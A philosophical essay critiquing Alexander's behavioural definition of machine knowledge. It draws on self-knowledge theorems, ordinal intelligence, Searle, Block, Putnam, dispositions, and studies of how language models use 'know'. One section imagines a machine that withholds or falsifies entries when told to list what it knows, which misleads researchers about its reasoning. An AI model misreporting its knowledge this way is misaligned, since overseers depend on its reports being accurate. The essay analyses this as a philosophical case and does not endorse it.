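Aldini, Fano and Graziani, in *Do the Self-knowing Machines Dream of Knowing their Factivity?*, later looked for a case in which a machine that knows its own code also knows its own truthfulness. They took φ(x) to be "program x outputs 1 when given its own number" and applied it to the machine's own number e. The machine then knows K(φ(e)) → φ(e), which they gloss as "If I know which universal TM I am, then I know my factivity." The gloss is much stronger than the result, which concerns only the sentence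 φ(e). Alexander's machine also already lists φ(e), by Löb's theorem, so trusting itself about that sentence requires no further assumption.

Some philosophers would object that a machine can hardly be a knower unless it knows that what it knows is true, since truth is part of the meaning of "know". In *The Rule of Global Necessitation*, Alexander (2012) answers with Gödel's distinction, from a 1951 lecture, between mathematical certainty and empirical conviction. Mathematicians may become convinced that everything they can prove is true on empirical grounds, such as a long record without contradictions. Aldini and colleagues report that Gödel thought the human mind might be equivalent to a finite machine in pure mathematics, in which case people could never know with mathematical certainty that everything the machine produced was correct. Alexander therefore sees nothing absurd in a knower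 who accepts K(φ) → φ but cannot prove it. He also rejects the name "believing machine" as disingenuous, because it would suggest that his machine might assert something false.

### Which half an AGI would give up

An AGI that understands English would probably not be like Alexander's machine. If it uses "know" as people do in casual speech, it will accept "whatever I know is true" because of what the word means, so it will have to be unsure about its code.

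The AGI can still read its code. If the engineer gives it a complete printout of its program, it can work out, sentence by sentence, what the program would print in reply to Alexander's command. But it cannot establish that K(φ) ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ Wₑ for every φ, which requires the printed sentences to be exactly the ones the AGI knows. Similarly, a careful person is certain that whatever she knows is true, but not that she knows everything she would claim to know.

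An observer who applies Definition 1 reads K(φ) as "the machine would list φ". The claim about the code is then a fact about a program, which the AGI can read off the printout. Truthfulness becomes the harder claim to establish, because it requires every sentence on an endless list to be true.

Theorem 1 guarantees that the two readings of "know" agree for an obedient machine. But if the AGI knew that it was obedient, it could combine knowledge of its code in the observer's sense with knowledge of its truthfulness in its own sense, and the proof would apply to it. So an AGI that satisfies the laws, understands "know" in the ordinary way and has access to its own program cannot know that it meets the obedience assumption. This conclusion, which Alexander does not draw, doesn't make the assumption false, since an AGI can be obedient without knowing it. But only an outsider could know that the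 assumption holds.

The theorem does not stop anyone from giving an AGI its source code, or stop the AGI from reading and even editing that code. Pointing this out may help researchers who are puzzled by the theorem.

### From knowing machines to AGIs

Logicians proved these theorems about knowing machines, not AGIs. Alexander argues that if no knowing machine can have some property, no suitably idealised AGI can have it either, because every such AGI is a knowing machine. But a proof that some knowing machine has a property doesn't show that an AGI can have it, because that machine might not be an AGI. For example, Carlson showed that some knowing machine can know that it is a machine, but the one he described might be unable to hold a conversation. Alexander still counts such a result as evidence that an AGI could do the same, unless there is a clear reason to think otherwise.

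The impossibility argument is valid, but it depends on the machine being "suitably idealised". The theorem covers only machines that satisfy E1, E2 and E3 and know the axioms of PA. Definition 1 guarantees none of these conditions, and Alexander uses the laws to classify AGIs, not to define them.

For example, suppose the engineer puts her note into a machine that does not draw conclusions. On command, it lists exactly the valid sentences, the axioms of PA and the contents of the note. The recursion theorem again provides an e that is correct for this machine. Every sentence on its list is then true. The valid sentences, the axioms and the sentences about its code are all true. A sentence K(φ) → φ could be false only if φ were a false sentence on the list. But φ is shorter than K(φ) → φ, so the shortest false sentence on the list cannot have this form, and no other kind of sentence on the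 list can be false.

By Definition 1, this machine is truthful and knows both its own code and its own truthfulness. It does not contradict the theorem, because it fails E2: the sentence D follows from things it lists, but it never lists D. Alexander writes that an AGI should certainly be able to take such a step, and he could reply that a machine that can't apply modus ponens is not what anyone means by an idealised AGI. That reply would add a requirement to the ones he stated when he described his AGIs. The theorem's result for AGIs is therefore conditional. If an AGI's list is truthful, includes the axioms of PA and leaves out nothing that follows from its contents, the list does not include both the AGI's code and its truthfulness.

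Researchers could rarely confirm the "if" part for a particular AGI by watching it, since no finite printout can show that a list contains all the logical consequences of its entries. The theorem is more useful for ruling out designs, because it shows that no machine can reason perfectly, make no mistakes and certify both facts about itself.

Definition 1 also makes possibility results easier to carry over than Alexander suggests. Suppose somebody builds an AGI, then changes only how it understands "know" in the listing command, so that the word means "follows from these axioms", where the axioms are those of a machine that knows it is a machine. Told to list what it knows, the AGI would list everything that follows from those axioms. It could still talk, plan and recite prime numbers, and Alexander allows each AGI its own notion of knowledge, so by Definition 1 it would know that it is a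 machine. If that seems too easy, the problem is with the definition, which counts a list as knowledge whatever else the machine can do with it.

### Measuring a machine by the ordinals it knows

Alexander also wanted a definition because of his measure of intelligence, which uses ordinals, numbers that continue past the finite ones. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, the first infinite ordinal, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω·2, ω² and beyond. There is no largest ordinal, but any sequence of ordinals that keeps getting smaller must stop after finitely many steps.

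Alexander names ordinals with computer programs. A program is a notation if everything it prints is also a notation, and it stands for the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal its outputs stand for. The program "End" prints nothing, so it stands for 0. "Print('End')" prints "End", so it stands for 1. A program that loops forever, printing notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on, stands for ω.

The intelligence of a truthful AGI is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which the AGI knows a notation. An AGI that recognises only the notations for finite numbers has intelligence ω. If it also recognises the looping program, its intelligence is at least ω + 1. Alexander argues that going much further takes pattern recognition, creativity and the ability to generalise, because any fixed method for reaching larger ordinals has a limit. No truthful AGI can reach the top of the scale,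 since no program can list all the notations and nothing else. Alexander does not claim that this is the one true measure of intelligence, and he suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name.

To restate the measure in terms of listing, Alexander adds a symbol O to EA, where O(c) means "c is the code of a computable ordinal". The intelligence of an AGI is then the supremum (least upper bound) of the ordinals that have some code c for which the AGI would list O(c). This version no longer mentions truthfulness, which it needs in order to exclude trivial programs. A program that lists O(c) for every number c, right or wrong, would score at least as high as any truthful AGI, because its false entries don't count against it and its true entries include every computable ordinal.

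With truthfulness restored, the measure leads to a theorem about machines that build machines. If X creates Y and knows both Y's code and Y's truthfulness, then X is more intelligent than Y. The proof is short:

1. If somebody told Y to spend eternity listing ordinal notations, it would produce some list.
2. X knows Y's code, so X can write a program P that prints this list. X doesn't have to run P.
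3. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that everything P prints is a notation. X therefore knows that P is a notation too.
4. P stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all those on Y's list, which is exactly Y's intelligence. Since X knows a notation for that ordinal, X's intelligence is greater.

If X and Y were the same machine, it would have to be more intelligent than itself, which is impossible. So for machines that know a little about ordinals, this is a second proof, without the sentence D, that a truthful machine cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness.

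Alexander used the theorem to cast doubt on an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. If each machine knows the code and the truthfulness of the next, their intelligence falls at every step, and the series must end. The later machines might still be faster and better at practical tasks. Machines could also avoid this limit by collaborating. Two machines could each write part of a third and keep their parts secret from each other, so that neither knows the third's full code. Alexander compares this with the Knight-Darwin law in biology, according to which no line of organisms can go on forever with only one parent in each generation.

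The weakest step in the argument against an explosion is the assumption that a parent knows its child is truthful. Alexander reasons that a machine that wants an intelligent child should design it not to believe mathematical falsehoods. But the machine could want a truthful child, and even succeed in making one, without knowing that it had. Alexander quotes Gödel's remark that a creator "necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures", but programmers often don't know whether the program they have just written will halt.

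Suppose a truthful machine that knows its own code creates a child by copying that code and adding O(c) as an axiom, where c is a number that the parent suspects, but does not know, to be the code of a very large ordinal. If the guess is right, the child may be truthful and more intelligent than its parent. The theorem permits this because it applies only when the parent knows that the child is truthful, and here the parent doesn't. Human mathematicians sometimes adopt axioms that they cannot prove to be safe, too.

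Alexander returned to groups of machines in the August 2020 paper *Self-referential theories*. There he writes about theories that refer to one another instead of agents that know things, because talk of agents "would not be worth the philosophical distraction". In terms of machines, he shows that there can be an infinite family in which every machine knows the exact code of every machine, including its own, and knows that the machines below it in some order are truthful. In another family, each machine also knows that it is truthful itself, but it knows exact codes only for the machines below it and knows only that it has some code of its own.

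Both results require an order with no endless descending chains, at least if the machines know basic facts about ordinals. Without that knowledge, some orders with such chains also work. Alexander proves this by contradiction, without producing an example. If no such order worked, one could use arithmetic and a symbol for arithmetical truth to define a set that is too complicated to define in that way.

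## A machine that lists sentences without understanding them

A simple program can print theorems of arithmetic, either from a table that a programmer filled in or by a blind search for proofs. If a machine responds to the listing command by running such a program, then by Definition 1 it knows every sentence it prints. A critic will object that the machine doesn't understand any of those sentences.

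### The Chinese room

The best-known argument of this kind is in the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle argued against the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. He discussed programs by Roger Schank that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man is served a burned hamburger and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer that he didn't, although the story doesn't state this.

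Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room. People pass him sheets of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing other symbols back. Unknown to him, the sheets contain a story and questions about it, and the symbols he hands back are the answers. If the rules are good enough, nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle says that it, like an adding machine, understands nothing.

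Searching for proofs in PA fits this argument well, because the rules depend only on the shapes of the symbols. Someone who had never heard of numbers could learn the axioms as patterns of ink, and modus ponens as an instruction to write B after writing both A and A → B. They would then write down many truths about numbers without knowing that the sentences were about anything.

Suppose the people outside the room pass in a Chinese translation of Alexander's command, and the rules make Searle write out theorems of PA forever. If we treat the room as the machine and accept the translation, then by Definition 1 the room knows all those theorems, although Searle may never have heard of most of them.

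The systems reply is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Some defenders respond that he would contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replies that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle".

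Suppose a man has memorised the rules and never tires. He lists the arithmetic he knows from school when given the command in English, but every theorem of PA when given it in Chinese. Under Definition 1, only the shorter list counts, because Alexander's command is in English. Searle would be happy with that answer, but it depends on the language of the command, which seems irrelevant to what the man knows. Supporters of the systems reply can explain the case better by saying that there are two knowers, each with its own list.

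Other replies change what is in the room. The robot reply adds cameras and arms, so that the symbols have some connection with the things they stand for. Searle answers that he could sit inside the robot and process symbols from the camera without knowing where they came from. It's also unclear how much a camera would help with arithmetic, since it can show three apples but not that there are infinitely many primes. The brain simulator reply uses a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle instead imagines a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and says neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

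The other minds reply is the most relevant to Alexander. According to this reply, we can tell that other people understand things only from their behaviour, so we should judge computers the same way. Searle answers that the question is what we attribute to others when we say they have mental states, not how we know they have them. This answer works even better against Definition 1 than against the reply. Someone who gives the other minds reply can treat behaviour as evidence of understanding, but under Definition 1, knowing a sentence is nothing more than being disposed to list it.

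Alexander could accept that his sense of "know" is not literal. Searle notes that people say an adding machine "knows how" to add, and he considers this a harmless metaphor. Alexander calls his definition pragmatic and offers it for studying the theoretical properties of an AGI's knowledge. The theorems about self-knowledge would still hold, because they apply to any list that obeys the laws, whether or not the machine understands it.

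Searle's argument also allows that some AGIs could understand things. He thinks that the brain is a machine, that it can be described as running any number of programs, and that other materials might produce understanding too. He denies only that running the right program is enough for understanding. Alexander assumes that a Turing machine could compute an AGI's outputs. An AGI could meet that assumption and also have whatever physical powers Searle thinks understanding requires.

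### A table of conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine whose lack of understanding is easier to see. He was arguing against the view that a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. This view was inspired by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

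Only finitely many conversations are short enough to type in an hour. Block imagines a huge team of programmers writing down every such conversation in which one side's contributions are sensible. When a judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, it looks for conversations that begin with A, B, C, and so on. The machine can chat sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it first. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

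Alexander assumes that an AGI can hold everyday conversations about knowledge, and Block's machine can do this too. If someone asks it "Do you know that 1 + 1 = 2?", it finds a stored conversation that begins with this question and prints the next line, perhaps "Of course". (Block's machine picks at random among suitable conversations. To make it deterministic, we can have it pick the first in alphabetical order.)

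As Block describes it, the machine could not carry out the listing command, because a finite table contains only finitely many sentences. But a programmer could easily fix this by making the command start a blind search for proofs in PA. The new machine would still use the table for conversation, but it would produce its list from the search, so it would know every theorem of PA under Definition 1.

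The table would have to be enormous. Block mentions an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10¹⁵ of these make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the particles in the universe. Block answers the objection that such a table is impossible by saying that his machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents are making a claim about the concept of intelligence. Alexander would have trouble making this objection, since he gives his own machines unlimited memory.

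Alexander could more easily object to the time limit. If we ignore death, boredom and limited memory, people can presumably converse sensibly forever, whereas Block's machine can converse only until its table runs out. Alexander idealises his AGIs in this way, so he could require them to converse forever as well as list forever. Block accepts that people probably have this unlimited ability under some idealisation. But he argues that describing the idealisation means distinguishing a person's language mechanisms from their memory and motivation, which a behaviourist can't do. Alexander never says that he is a behaviourist, but he wanted a definition that didn't depend on a machine's internals.

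Block also describes machines that have no time limit. In one, programmers who never see the questions keep adding to the tape. Another computes the movements of every particle in a person's body to work out what the person would type. Block thinks this simulator would not be intelligent either, but his verdict is less convincing here because the simulation, unlike the table, includes a counterpart of everything that happens in the person's brain.

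In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar rejects Block's conclusion even for the table. In his version, a computer replaces your brain and controls your body by radio. It looks up each pattern of signals from your senses in a spreadsheet, which specifies how your body should move and which spreadsheet to open next. The spreadsheets are so complete that your body behaves exactly as it would have with your brain. For Pelczar, a cognitive property such as believing that voles are mammals is a property of how a brain's outputs depend on its inputs. What happens in between makes no difference, so on his view the computer would have the same beliefs as you.

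If Pelczar is right, an AGI could understand arithmetic even if it worked by looking things up, provided that its inputs and outputs were related in the right way. But this does not apply to a program that only prints theorems, because it prints the same thing whatever anyone says to it and so shares almost none of the input-output properties of a person who understands arithmetic. Pelczar and Block could therefore agree that printing a list of theorems is not enough for understanding, though they disagree about whether the right behaviour in every other situation would be enough.

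### How much English the machine has to understand

Alexander would not call the theorem printer an AGI either, because it can't hold a conversation. Definition 1 applies only to machines that are competent in English, so the critic must then ask what that competence includes.

Suppose it includes only the ability to converse as well as a casual speaker. Then the machine that combines Block's table with a proof search qualifies, and it knows all the theorems of PA. Theorem 2 still holds, but Theorem 1 has a problem because it compares the list with what the machine knows in its own sense of "know". If Block is right about the table, this machine has no such sense.

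Alternatively, competence might include understanding what the words mean. This excludes the combined machine and gives Theorem 1 a subject matter. But then researchers can't tell from a machine's conversation whether Definition 1 applies to it, and they have to settle what understanding is before they can use the definition. This undermines Alexander's purpose in proposing it, which was to let them work without first settling what knowledge is.

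His text suggests the second reading, since he says the AGI is capable of "understanding the everyday English word 'know'". The command also requires more than everyday English, because most casual speakers have never seen a sentence of EA and would not recognise S(S(0)) as the number 2. A machine might therefore fully understand "know" without understanding the sentences on its list.

### What understanding a theorem adds to listing it

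Someone can know what a theorem says, and that it is true, without understanding why it is true. Avigad (2026) argues in *Mathematical Understanding* that understanding in mathematics consists of abilities, such as finding a proof, adapting it to a new problem or recognising when a general result applies. He describes knowledge as the static network of definitions, theorems and proofs available to us at any moment, and understanding as what enables us to use that network and discover more. He quotes the mathematician William Thurston's remark that people new to computers might print out the first 10,000 primes, only to find that they didn't really want the list.

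One of Avigad's examples is the theorem that if two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For instance, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product is 65 = 4² + 7². One proof just multiplies out the brackets and rearranges the result:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

This proves the theorem but, as Avigad says, leaves it mysterious. Another proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i² = −1. Multiplying such a number by a − bi gives its norm, a² + b², so the sums of two squares are exactly the norms. The norm of a product is the product of the norms, and the theorem follows immediately.

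Someone who understands the second proof can extend it. If we replace i with √−2, the norm becomes a² + 2b², and the same argument shows that the product of two numbers of this form also has this form. For example, 3 = 1² + 2·1² and 11 = 3² + 2·1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2·4². Someone who had only checked the algebra in the first proof might not think to look for this.

Definition 1 does not account for any of this. A machine that has both proofs, a machine that has only the first and a machine that copied the theorem from a table all list the same sentence, so under the definition they all know it. The definition also cannot capture degrees of understanding, because a sentence is either on a list or not.

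Further commands, such as "Prove this theorem in another way" or "Find a similar theorem about a² + 2b²", would not test whether a machine with unlimited time understands the theorem. Avigad's account encourages such tests, because he thinks a theory of understanding can leave aside whether the abilities belong to a student, a program or a neural network. But he also points out that a mathematician looking for a proof has a huge number of possible next steps, and that understanding guides her through them. A blind search soon gets lost among them. Alexander's idealisation, however, lets the search go on forever, so the machine will eventually find every proof in PA, including the one about a² + 2b², without needing understanding to guide it.

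Alexander can reply that he was defining knowledge, not understanding, and Avigad also treats them as different. A student who learns the theorem from a reliable textbook knows that it is true before she understands why. This reply works for a machine that copied the theorem but knows what it says. It doesn't work for the machine that combines a table with a blind search, because that machine, unlike the student, doesn't know that the theorem is about numbers.

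### Two machines that mean different things by "know"

Suppose two AGIs fully understand English and arithmetic but have different standards for knowledge. The Prover thinks it knows a sentence only if it has proved it from the axioms of PA. The Bettor also counts as known any sentence it considers at least 99% likely. Both obey the listing command, and their lists might differ as follows.

| Sentence | On the Prover's list | On the Bettor's list |
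|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | yes | yes |
| PA is consistent | no | yes |
| Pólya's conjecture | no | yes |

The Prover never lists "PA is consistent", because PA cannot prove it. The Bettor lists it because mathematicians have used PA for more than a century without finding a contradiction. But the Bettor can also list falsehoods. Pólya's conjecture, from 1919, states that for every n greater than 1, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors separately (so 12 = 2 · 2 · 3 has three). This is true for every n up to 906,150,256 and false for the next one. If the Bettor checks the first 900 million cases and becomes 99% sure, it lists the conjecture. It may later find the counterexample and list the negation as well.

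Another difference is that the Prover lists whatever follows from its entries, as E2 requires, but the Bettor may not. Suppose the Bettor assigns a probability of 98% to φ and ψ both being true, 1% to only φ being true and 1% to neither being true. Then φ has a probability of 99%, and so does φ → ψ, which is false only if φ is true and ψ isn't. The Bettor lists both of them but not ψ, whose probability is only 98%. The theorem that a machine cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness therefore applies to the Prover but not to the Bettor.

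Alexander's definition is uniform across AGIs, as he claims, in the sense that each machine's list matches what that machine calls knowledge. But the lists don't measure the same thing. According to Definition 1, the Bettor knows that PA is consistent and the Prover does not, even though they may have the same evidence and be equally confident. Similarly, if two people are asked how many friends they have, the one who gives the larger number may just be counting colleagues.

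This matters for Alexander's measure of intelligence, which depends on the ordinals for which a machine knows a notation. Suppose both machines are 99.9% sure that a program c stands for some very large ordinal, but neither can prove it. Only the Bettor lists O(c). If it is right, and everything else it lists is also true, it may score higher than the Prover just because it uses the word "know" more loosely.

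Alexander could set a single standard by asking for all the sentences that the machine has proved from PA. The lists would then be comparable, but he would no longer be leaving the notion of knowledge to the machine. He could also argue that machines with a good command of English would not differ this much, though fluent English speakers do differ in this way. A mathematician may refuse to say she knows a conjecture is true when she is 99% sure of it, then say she knows the shop is open when she is less sure of that.

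Contextualism can explain how she is right both times. But Alexander's comparison with Williamson's contextualism, made in a one-line footnote to his argument about circularity, does not support his claim of uniformity. If the standard for "know" depends on the speaker's situation, a researcher who says "the Bettor knows that PA is consistent, but the Prover doesn't" should be applying one standard to both machines. Definition 1 instead applies each machine's own standard to it. A contextualist would also expect a single machine to produce different lists for a logician and a child, and the command does not specify who is asking.

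### How language models handle "know" and "believe"

Real language models have learned these verbs from text, and researchers have tested how well they use them. In 2024, *Belief in the Machine* introduced KaBLE, a set of questions about knowledge, belief and fact. Models often failed to recognise that whatever someone knows must be true. They also had more trouble with beliefs the user stated in the first person than with beliefs the user attributed to someone else. Claude 3.5 sometimes took "know" to require comprehensive understanding. A model that applied this standard when listing what it knows might leave out sentences it would readily assert.

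Mirac Suzgun and colleagues published a later version in November 2025 as *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, with results for 24 models. All had trouble acknowledging false beliefs that users expressed in the first person. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and DeepSeek R1's from over 90% to 14.4%.

In this part of KaBLE, the user says "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?", so the correct answer is always yes. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tried to find out why models get these questions wrong. They gave ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) the same questions with 18 different expressions in place of "believe". With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower when X was false than when it was true. The gap grew to 50 points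 with "vaguely remember". With "seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher when X was false.

Nguyen and Salim concluded that the models were mostly answering the wrong question. Instead of checking what the user had said, they checked whether X was true. When a model's written reasoning included such a fact-check, it got only 25.1% of the questions about false claims right, compared with 75.8% otherwise. This could have been a coincidence of which questions prompted fact-checking, so the researchers also varied the instructions. Telling the models not to fact-check raised their average accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% for "believe" and three similar expressions, while telling them to fact-check lowered it to 37.2%. The models were therefore able to do the task, at least when someone made clear what it was. (Nguyen and Salim did not test closed frontier models, which may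 behave differently.)

A model that answers "Is X true?" when someone asks "Do I believe X?" might also list what it takes to be true when given the command to list what it knows. These two lists would differ little for the Bettor but a lot for the Prover. The evidence is indirect, because the questions are about the user's beliefs, not the model's knowledge, and "know" was not among the 18 expressions.

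The choice of verb affects people's judgements too. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) examined 41 open-weight models and found that both models and people were more likely to attribute a false belief to a character when the question used "thinks". This may be because "John thinks it's in the box" weakly suggests that it isn't. Patterns in text could in principle explain the verb's average effect on people's answers, but not the effect of what the character knew. So a model could learn much of how people respond to these verbs from word patterns alone, without being as good as people at working out what someone knows.

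A sentence that the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed in 1942 tests this more directly. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, yet it is absurd to assert. EA has similar sentences, of the form φ ∧ ¬K(φ). For example, a truthful AGI never lists "M never halts" for the Turing machine M that halts only if the AGI lists that sentence. "M never halts, and I don't know that M never halts" is therefore true of the AGI. But if the AGI satisfies E1, E2 and E3, it cannot list this sentence. If it did, it would also list the first half, which would make the second half false.

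Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 12 models Moore's kind of sentence in English, using 200 different statements in place of "it is raining". Overall, the models judged these sentences to make less sense than ordinary ones but more sense than outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences did not make the models accept them more often, but the models accepted them much more often when the speaker was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and so was not asserting it. When the models reasoned before answering, this context raised acceptance by 53 percentage points on average, compared with 6 points for ordinary sentences.

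The researchers then asked each model what Robin could say in various situations and, separately, what situation Robin could be in if she said various things. A model that judged the sentences by thinking about the speaker should give matching answers, but the models' answers didn't match. In their written reasoning, they tended to recall the paradox and apply a rule about it, and some models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of cases. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. The models still did more than Block's machine can, because they could apply a rule to sentences and situations they had probably never seen, whereas the machine could accept the sentence on the worksheet only if a programmer had stored that exact conversation.

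## A machine that does not report what it knows

A machine can understand the word "know" perfectly and still give the wrong list if it disobeys the command. Suppose a machine knows every theorem of PA in its own sense but answers Alexander's command with an empty list. By Definition 1, it knows nothing. Suppose another machine believes that 1 + 1 = 2 but lists 1 + 1 = 3 instead. By Definition 1, it knows that 1 + 1 = 3 and does not know that 1 + 1 = 2.

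Alexander excludes both machines by assuming obedience, which the proof of Theorem 1 requires. Theorem 2 and the results about which sentences a list can contain still hold without that assumption, but the list no longer has to match anything the machine itself would call knowledge.

A machine that withholds even one result can mislead researchers about how well it reasons. Suppose a machine lists every theorem of PA except φ, which it has proved. It lists 0 = 0 and 0 = 0 → φ but not φ, so it fails E2. A researcher who classifies machines by the four laws might conclude that this one can't apply modus ponens, although it reasons perfectly and has only withheld φ.

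### Pain that nobody shows

In *Brains and Behavior*, a paper about pain, Putnam (1965) made the classic objection to defining mental states by behaviour. He was attacking logical behaviourism, the view that one can translate all talk about the mind into talk about what people do or would do. Its supporters had taken the idea from mathematics, where logicians had defined the natural numbers as certain kinds of sets. Definition 1 similarly replaces "X knows φ" with a claim about what X would write. Putnam's objection also works against more modest definitions like Alexander's, which covers only one formal language and is not meant to tell us what "know" means.

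Putnam imagines a community of "super-spartans", who have trained themselves to suppress every involuntary sign of pain, such as wincing, screaming or sweating. They feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone else, but they hide it for ideological reasons, and if they mention it, they do so in a pleasant voice. A behaviourist could still point to these reports. So Putnam then imagines "super-super-spartans", who have also given up talking about pain and pretend not to know the word. One of them may be thinking that the pain is intolerable and that a scream would disgrace the family. If this story makes sense, people can be in pain without being disposed to show it or report it.

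According to Putnam, pain causes behaviour only in combination with a person's beliefs, desires and values. He compares pain to a disease. When scientists discovered that a virus causes polio, doctors said that some patients with all the symptoms did not have polio. If "polio" had just meant the symptoms, the doctors would have contradicted themselves.

Knowledge alone also does not produce behaviour. A machine that knows φ will list it only if something else in the machine makes it comply with the command. If the machine that answers with an empty list still used the theorems of PA whenever it designed a bridge, most people would say that it knows them.

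A behaviourist might reply that if John knows English and sincerely says he is in pain, then he is in pain. Putnam answers that this helps behaviourism only if sincerity is a matter of overt behaviour. Obedience plays the same role in Theorem 1 as sincerity does in this reply. A machine is obedient if its list matches what it knows in its own sense, so we can't tell from the list alone whether it is obedient.

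Putnam also considers the objection that the story is untestable because nobody could tell super-super-spartans from people who really have no idea what pain is. He replies that scientists could examine their brains, even though their overt behaviour would be the same. Suppose scientists discovered a new kind of brain wave and found a simple way to decode it into English. If the decoded waves matched what ordinary people said they were thinking, and a super-super-spartan's waves decoded as "This pain is intolerable", it would be reasonable to conclude that the super-super-spartan was in pain. Further evidence could overturn that conclusion, and Putnam imagines a second kind of wave, found only in super-super-spartans, that decodes as a boast about fooling the scientists with the first kind.

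Researchers could try to decode a machine's internal states in the same way, but a method that works on one machine may fail on another. This is why Alexander refused to define knowledge as the contents of Memory Bank 35.

### When the command changes what the machine knows

Imagine a shy chameleon that is green when it sits alone but blushes red whenever anyone looks at it. Suppose we define a thing as red if and only if it would look red to normal observers in good light. The chameleon then counts as red even when it is alone and green. Suikkanen uses this example in *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy* to illustrate the conditional fallacy, a mistake that Robert Shope identified in 1978. Southwood explains in *Contractualism for Us as We Are* that a theory commits this fallacy when it gives wrong verdicts about the actual world because the circumstances it asks us to imagine are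 different from the actual ones.

Definition 1 also requires us to imagine that somebody gives the machine a command. Alexander's machines respond to what they hear, so the command might change what they know.

Philosophers have studied this problem most closely for dispositions such as fragility. The simple account is that a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. C. B. Martin refuted accounts of this kind with a device he called an electro-fink, which makes a dead wire live as soon as a conductor touches it. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, so the simple account implies that the dead wire is already live. In reverse, the device makes a live wire go dead when touched, and the simple account implies that the wire was never live. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, adds that the reversed device could simply be a fast circuit breaker. He calls a disposition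 finkish if it would vanish when tested.

A machine's knowledge can be finkish too. Suppose a machine stores φ and uses it every day, but whenever anyone asks for a list, a security routine erases φ before the machine answers. The machine then lists everything it still knows. By Definition 1, it never knew φ. This machine is a counterexample to Theorem 1 even though it obeys the command. The proof assumes that an obedient machine would list φ if and only if it knows φ, but it does not distinguish what the machine knows before the command from what it knows afterwards.

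Sentences that contain K cause problems even without a security routine. Suppose again that the machine receives the command at noon and only then works out, by one o'clock, that 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime. Let ψ be the sentence "2⁶¹ − 1 is prime". This time, the machine is aware at noon that it has not settled whether ψ is true, so it knows ¬K(ψ) in its own sense. It could obey the command in at least three ways.

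| How the machine takes the command | What it lists | What it knew at noon, by Definition 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Write down each thing as soon as you know it | ¬K(ψ) at 12:01 and ψ at one o'clock | ψ and ¬K(ψ) |
| Leave out any report of ignorance that further thought might overturn | ψ | ψ, but not ¬K(ψ) |
| Write down only what you knew when the command arrived | ¬K(ψ) | ¬K(ψ), but not ψ |

Only the last row gives the right answer about noon. In the first row, each entry was correct when the machine wrote it, but K has no date and Definition 1 ignores the order of the list. To an observer, ¬K(ψ) means that the machine would never list ψ, which is false, so the machine fails E3 without making a mistake. In the second row, the machine knew at noon that it did not know ψ, and the command destroyed that knowledge.

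Even a machine that tries to list only what it knew at noon may fail, because the request itself can add to what it knows. Suppose it knows that 1 + 1 = 2 but has never considered whether it knows this. The words "which you know" in the request prompt it to consider this, so by the time it starts writing, it also knows K(1 + 1 = 2).

Alexander's seclusion clause solves part of the problem, because nobody can teach the machine anything while it is writing. The clause also stops anyone from interfering in the way a sorcerer does in one of Lewis's examples, where he will cast a spell to protect a fragile glass the moment anything strikes it. An engineer might similarly plan to erase φ as soon as she hears the command, and seclusion would prevent that. But the command still reaches the machine, and seclusion can't stop the changes that the command sets off inside it.

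The definition could require the machine's knowledge to stay the same while it responds, but researchers can't apply that condition unless they already have another way to tell what the machine knows. Lewis reports a similar warning from Martin, that an account of dispositions becomes circular if it holds a thing's dispositions fixed. Requiring everything inside the machine to stay the same would not work either, because the machine would then not list anything. Lewis similarly points out that a glass whose internal character stayed completely unchanged could not bend or vibrate when struck, so it would not break.

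Lewis's own solution holds fixed only the property that does the causing. Roughly, a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if the glass were struck and kept B for long enough, the blow and B would together cause it to break. Similarly, a machine would know φ if it has some internal property that, if it lasted long enough, would combine with the command to cause the machine to list φ. For the machine with the security routine, that property could be having φ in its memory. If φ stayed there, the machine would list it, so the machine knows φ on this definition.

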